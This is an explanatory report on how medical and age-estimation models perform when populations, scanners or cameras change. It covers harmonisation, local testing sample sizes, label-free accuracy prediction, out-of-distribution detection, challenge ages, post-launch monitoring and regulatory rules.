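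The researchers subtracted 8.2 years from every estimate, which left the 2.7-year difference between the groups unchanged. Without healthy people from the same study, they could have mistaken the whole 10.9 years for an effect of depression and anxiety. Subtracting a constant can't correct errors that vary with age, and the mean absolute error in the healthy group remained 6.0 years.

A gap is harder to explain when both the scanner and the population change. According to the review *Brain age prediction from MRI scans in neurodegenerative diseases*, most models have been trained mainly on North Americans and Europeans. *Brain clocks capture diversity and disparities in aging and dementia* tested models trained in other regions on people in Latin America and the Caribbean. The models overestimated ages by an average of 5.6 years when using scans of brain activity and 5.2 years when using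 electrical recordings from the scalp. Models trained in Latin America and the Caribbean underestimated the ages of people elsewhere.

Either poorer health or any consistent difference in equipment could produce this pattern, so the reversal doesn't identify the cause. Even models trained and tested on Latin American and Caribbean data overestimated ages by three to five years and had larger errors overall.

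Aguzin Parrilli and Belzunce found only a small effect of ethnicity within their dataset, and only in some models. This is weak evidence about other countries, because all the participants lived in the United States and about 85% were white.

### What harmonisation can repair

Harmonisation adjusts measurements from different scanners to make them comparable. *Disrupted Brain Hierarchical Organization in Alzheimer’s Disease Progression* describes ComBat, a widely used method that represents each measurement, such as the thickness of one region, as

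average + effects of age, sex and diagnosis + site shift + site scale · remaining difference.

ComBat estimates each site's shift and scale and removes them, while keeping the effects of age, sex and diagnosis. *Increased Brain-Age Gap in Young Adults With Psychotic Experiences* used a version of this method to reduce the share of leftover variation associated with the scanner from 20% to 2%. The resulting model had an average error of 3.7 years on new people from its own data and 4.3 years on an outside dataset.

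Harmonisation can't separate a scanner effect from a difference between people when the two always occur together. Suppose one hospital scans only healthy people and another scans only patients, and the patients' brains look five years older. Either the scanner or the illness could account for all five years. Scanning the same volunteers at both hospitals would separate the two effects. If each country's scans come only from its own residents, removing every difference between sites also removes any real difference in brain health between the countries.

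Making scans from different sites more alike, known as harmonisation, doesn't always improve age estimates. *Brain-age prediction* compared seven harmonisation methods using brain measurements from 35,683 healthy people and found that models were more accurate without harmonisation. This may be because sites often recruit people of different ages, so adjusting for site can remove some information about age.

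Harmonisation can also change the medical conclusion. In *Multi-cohort, multi-sequence harmonisation for cerebrovascular brain age*, harmonisation made age estimates more accurate but raised the average gap. The largest change was in a group whose brains had looked younger than their calendar age in an earlier study. The researchers advise checking such results against the unharmonised gap and other measures of health.

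A hospital that was not part of the original harmonisation has no estimated shift or scale. *ComBat‐Predict Enhances Generalizability of Neuroimaging Models to New Sites* proposes estimating them from fewer local scans. In tests on American data, the method reduced bias in predictions of cortical thickness at new sites. The hospital still needs some scans of its own, and if they all come from patients, it may again be impossible to separate the effects of the scanner from those of the disease.

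## How can a model be checked before and during use on a new population?

The most reliable check is to test the model on people from the new population for whom the correct answers are already known. Some methods can estimate accuracy without those answers, but each depends on an assumption about how the population differs, and only labelled cases from the new population can confirm it.

### A labelled local test

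Suppose a firm tests an age estimator in a new country on photographs of 300 randomly sampled 17-year-olds, and the estimator accepts none of them. If the true acceptance rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is 0.99%, so the firm can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. One acceptance would raise this limit to 1.6%, and three would raise it to 2.6%. An estimator with a true rate of 0.5% would have only a 22% chance of accepting nobody, so a test of this size can easily fail to show that a good estimator's rate is below 1%.

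To set this limit separately for women and men from each of six regions, the firm needs 300 people in each of the 12 groups, or 3,600 in total. Each limit then has a 5% risk of being too low. To be 95% confident in all 12 limits at once, the firm needs about 546 people per group, or about 6,550 in total.

The firm has to report the groups separately because a pooled figure can hide a failure. If one group makes up 5% of the sample and the estimator accepts 20% of that group and nobody else, the pooled rate is 1%.

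Measuring a group's bias, or mean error, takes fewer people than measuring the rate of a rare error. If an estimator's errors have a standard deviation of 3 years, 36 people are enough to measure a group's bias to within about one year. A firm that can't find 300 people per group could therefore still detect a bias of two years. In the earlier bell-curve example, a bias of that size let six times as many 17-year-olds pass a challenge age of 25.

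A test's result also depends on the mix of ages in its sample. Hanaoka and colleagues say that a test of a working system should normally include each age and sex in the proportions expected in use. On NIST's office photographs, the algorithm cognitec-000 accepted an average of 0.3% of 14-year-olds and 2.7% of 17-year-olds at a challenge age of 25. It would accept 0.7% of a sample with 70% 14-year-olds and 10% each of 15-, 16- and 17-year-olds, but 2.2% of a sample with 70% 17-year-olds and 10% of each younger age.

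Recruiting a representative sample can be difficult. Biometric Update's *Facial age estimation adoption puts pressure on ecosystem* reports that some pupils opted out of Australia's 2025 trial of age-check technology, although many joined after watching their classmates take part. If the minors who opt out tend to look older than those who take part, the test will understate how many minors the software accepts.

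### Predicting accuracy without labels

Labels can be slow or expensive to collect, so researchers have tried to estimate accuracy from the new inputs alone.

Developers can estimate a model's accuracy on a new population by reweighting old test results. Suppose a model is right on 90% of indoor photographs and 70% of outdoor ones. If 80% of the new photographs were taken outdoors, its expected accuracy is 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 70 = 74%.

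One method predicts a classifier's accuracy on a new population from the confidence it attaches to each answer. Suppose the model is right on 900 of 1,000 labelled cases from the original source. The method finds the confidence level that 900 of the 1,000 cases exceed, say 0.7. If 780 of 1,000 new cases exceed 0.7, the predicted accuracy is 78%.

A third approach compares the answers of several models. Miller and colleagues found a straight-line relationship between models' accuracy on familiar data and their accuracy on new data. The rate at which pairs of models agree often follows nearly the same line, and researchers can measure agreement without labels. If pairs that agree on 90% of familiar cases agree on 80% of new ones, a model that is 90% accurate on familiar data should be about 80% accurate on the new data.

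In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared ten methods for predicting a model's performance, using 1,444 trained models and 29 datasets with distribution shifts. For each dataset, they ranked the models by predicted performance and by true accuracy, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. They counted a method as effective if the correlation exceeded 0.7.

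| Test data | Confidence method | Agreement method | Effective methods, of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photos with artificial damage | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 |
| Objects against new backgrounds | 0.97 | 0.93 | 9 |
| Re-collected ImageNet | 0.99 | 1.00 | 5 |
| Wildlife photos from new cameras | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Tumour images from a new hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 | 2 |
| Celebrity faces, worst group | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0 |
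| Chest X-rays, worst group | 0.05 | −0.53 | 1 |

The methods worked well on artificial damage, which earlier studies had used most often, but poorly on many real shifts. On the tumour images, the models that the agreement method ranked highest tended to be among the worst.

Shortcuts are a likely reason for the poor results on the worst groups. In the celebrity pictures, most blond people are women, so models learn to associate blond hair with women and can be very confident that a blond man isn't blond. When Yu and colleagues formed groups without such a misleading link in another experiment, the methods did much better.

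These correlations also measure only how well a method ranks models, which is easier than estimating their accuracy. A method could rank 30 models perfectly while overestimating the accuracy of each by 20 percentage points. The ranking would help someone choose between models, but a hospital with a single model needs to know how accurate it is, and only a few of the methods estimate that directly.

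Concept shift is even harder to detect. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that methods for estimating performance without labels commonly assume that the relation between input and answer hasn't changed. In the earlier income example, people of the same age, education and occupation give the model the same input in both regions, so it outputs "yes" with the same confidence, and other models agree with it just as often. All three approaches would predict 60% accuracy for these people in the second region, but the true figure is 40%.

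### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A detector of unfamiliar inputs checks each input separately, so it can flag one before the model gives an answer. Some detectors look for low confidence in the model's output. Others measure how far an input's features lie from those of the training examples, or use a second model that has learned what the training data look like. Most reduce the evidence to a single score and flag any input whose score passes a cutoff.

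Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* that a single score works well for separating familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones but poorly for identifying what has changed. They tested detectors on models trained on small photographs of ten kinds of object. Pictures of butterflies, handwritten digits and altered versions of the original photographs all got unusual scores, but the scores for the different kinds overlapped heavily.

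An operator's options after a warning depend on its cause. The user can take another picture if the room is too dark, but that won't help if the software has never been trained on people like the user. In that case, the operator needs a local test.

The paper also proves that, under mild conditions, any single score will miss some changes. For example, a detector that measured only sharpness would give the same scores to equally sharp photographs of Norwegian adults and Ghanaian teenagers. Jaziri and colleagues instead propose adding noise to a picture, using a generative model to remove it step by step, and comparing the results with the original on several measures. Their method matched or beat existing detectors and could also identify the kind of change, but like the accuracy predictions, it can't detect concept shift.

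Detection also helps against cheating. At a workshop that Biometric Update covered, Cognitec's Christopher Gaul warned that users could submit bad photographs to push their estimates towards the average age. Rejecting such photographs would make this harder.

### Repairing a model that fails the test

Recalibration keeps the model but adjusts its outputs to match local results. If only 20% of local patients with a predicted risk of 40% turn out to be ill, the software can report 20% instead. This requires labelled local cases and works best when the model still ranks patients correctly. An adjustment that only raises or lowers the scores doesn't change the order of the patients, so the AUC stays the same. For the same reason, correcting bone ages in Georgia removed most of the average bias but left most of the error for individual children.

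If only the frequency of the answers has changed, a simpler correction is enough:

new odds = old odds × (local odds of the condition / odds of the condition in the training data).

In the earlier medical test, odds of 9 to 1 in the clinic become 9 × (0.05/0.95) = 0.47, or a probability of 32%, in a population where 5% are ill.

The screening programme could even estimate that 5% without diagnosing anyone. With p for the share who are ill,

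share of positive results = 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p).

If 14% of results are positive, p is 5%. This works only if the test's error rates are the same as in the clinic. If the test gave false alarms for 15% of healthy people instead of 10%, 18.75% of results would be positive and the formula would give a p of 11%, more than twice its true value.

Fine-tuning on labelled local data can handle more kinds of shift, including some concept shifts, because the model can learn the new relation between input and answer from the labels. It needs more labels than recalibration, and developers have to keep some people out of training to test the updated model. Fine-tuning on a narrow local sample can also make the model worse for people outside it, as happened when Paplhám and Franc fine-tuned an age estimator on mugshots.

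A developer can also keep the old model unchanged and train a second model to predict when the old one is wrong. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) calls this second model an audit model and gives an example in which the old model becomes unreliable only when one input falls below a certain value. The audit model only has to learn that cutoff, which is easier than learning the whole task again. It still needs labelled cases from the new population to learn where the old model fails.

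The software can then withhold an answer in cases it is likely to get wrong. This is useful only if there is another way to decide those cases, such as a doctor's examination or an identity document. It can also burden some groups more than others. If the software rejects 2% of one group's photographs and 20% of another's, people in the second group will need another check ten times as often, even if it is equally accurate for both groups on the photographs it accepts.

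### Raising the challenge age

A challenge age is a form of refusal, and raising it reduces wrong acceptances without changing the model. The figures below, from NIST's August 2025 edition, are for cognitec-000 on office photographs.

| Challenge age | 17-year-olds accepted | Adults sent to another check |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.7% | 13.9% |
| 28 | 0.6% | 20.2% |

The acceptance rates are averages over NIST's 12 groups, and the adult figures give equal weight to every age from 18 to 71. Most of the extra checks on adults result from the challenge-age rule, so a better algorithm could do little to reduce them. With a challenge age of 25, an estimator that made no errors would still send everyone aged 18 to 24 to another check, which is 13.0% of those adults. With a challenge age of 28, it would send 18.5%.

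The share of adults sent to another check also depends on the ages of the service's users. If its adult users were spread evenly over the ages 18 to 30, a perfect estimator would send 54% of them to another check at a challenge age of 25 and 77% at 28.

The choice of challenge age also depends on how many minors try to get in. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 users are 17 and the rest are adults with the even mix of ages in NIST's calculation. Raising the challenge age from 25 to 28 would keep out about one more 17-year-old and send about 60 more adults to another check. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the harm the age limit is meant to prevent.

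Raising the challenge age can offset a known bias. If an estimator makes one group look three years too old, raising the challenge age by three years restores the acceptance rate that group would have had without the bias. But it doesn't remove the inequality between groups. For people aged 14 to 17, a higher challenge age cut cognitec-000's acceptance rate from 1.4% to 0.3% for girls and from 0.5% to 0.1% for boys, so the girls' rate remained about three times the boys'.

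The threshold, or challenge age, also has to suit the legal age. Biometric Update reports that when the legal age is 21, Regula's algorithm accepts 12.0% of 20-year-olds at a challenge age of 25 and 3.1% at 28.

Some developers offer a yes-or-no classifier trained for one age limit, rather than estimating an age and comparing it with a threshold. Gaul said that Cognitec's classifier wrongly flags fewer adults as underage than its age estimator does. But Hanaoka and colleagues found that none of the dedicated classifiers in NIST's test did better than comparing an estimated age with the threshold. A company can reduce false flags by accepting more people, so Gaul's comparison would need to include the number of minors each method accepts to show that the classifier is better.

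### Monitoring after launch

A model that passes its local test can get worse when the users, cameras or software change. Operators can watch for this without labels by recording the average estimate, the share of pictures the software can't process and the share of people it sends to another check, separately for each type of device and, where possible, each group. A sudden change in these figures is a sign that something is different, but it doesn't identify the cause. For example, if the share of users estimated to be over 25 rises from 60% to 70%, the service may have attracted older users, or a new phone camera may be making people look older.

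Measuring errors after launch is harder because operators seldom learn the correct answers. In an age check, people with low estimates may show an identity document, which reveals their true age. People with high estimates pass without showing one, so the operator never finds out which of them were minors.

The operator could fill this gap by asking a random sample of accepted users for proof of age, but the sample would need to be large. Suppose 1,000 17-year-olds and 9,000 adults try to enter, and the system accepts 2.7% of the 17-year-olds and 86.1% of the adults. Only about 0.35% of the accepted users would be minors. Checking 1% of accepted users, about 78 people, would give the operator roughly a one-in-four chance of finding even one minor. Minors might also leave when asked for a document, and the operator couldn't assume that everyone who left was a minor.

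Hospitals usually learn more about their patients, but the model can change the outcomes used to evaluate it. If a sepsis alarm leads a doctor to give antibiotics early and the patient never develops sepsis, the alarm will look false in the records. Retraining on those records could make the model less likely to flag patients like the ones it had helped.

### What rules and standards require

The testing standards are still incomplete. As of March 2026, according to Biometric Update, the first part of ISO/IEC 27566, the international standard for age checks, had been published. It provides a general framework, but the parts on technical approaches and on analysing and comparing systems were still committee drafts. Chris Allgrove of Ingenium Biometrics, a testing laboratory, said that companies were introducing age estimation faster than laboratories could develop ways to test it. He stressed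 that the people in a test must match the intended use.

Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, says in its 2025 guidance that age checks should be technically accurate, robust, reliable and fair, but it sets no maximum error rate. For fairness, it asks that machine-learning systems be trained and tested on data that reflect the diversity of the target population. Australia's eSafety Commissioner enforces a rule that social media platforms must take "reasonable steps" to prevent people under 16 from having accounts, which also sets no maximum error rate.

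A settlement between Meta and the attorneys general of most American states sets numerical limits on the share of minors whom an age check may wrongly classify as adults. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) reports that a federal judge signed the judgment on 26 August 2026. EFF (2026), a digital rights group that opposes the settlement, reproduces the clauses on accuracy.

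| Type of age check | Deadline | Ages 16 to 17 | Ages 13 to 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercially available | one year | 10% | 3% |
| Meta's own | one year | 14% | 7% |
| Meta's own | two years | 10% | 5% |

The limits exclude cases in which someone deliberately evades the check. Meta must separately discourage evasion, for example by limiting attempts, and must test its methods every year. It must also monitor users' behaviour for signs that someone classified as an adult is a teenager. This monitoring could uncover some errors that an age check alone would miss, though not a representative sample of them. EFF objects that the settlement sets no limit on how many adults Meta may wrongly treat as minors and gives those adults only a right to appeal.

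Of these rules, Ofcom's guidance and the settlement come closest to requiring evidence on the population served. Ofcom asks for diverse test data but doesn't specify a sample size or a maximum gap between groups. The settlement's limits cover Meta's users in the states that signed, but they are set by age alone, so a method could meet them and still fail one group badly. On NIST's office photographs, the algorithm Innovatrics submitted in July 2025 accepted an average of 2.5% of 16-year-olds and 4.8% of 17-year-olds at a challenge age of 25. Both averages are well within a 10% limit, but the algorithm accepted 17% of 17-year-old women from East Africa.
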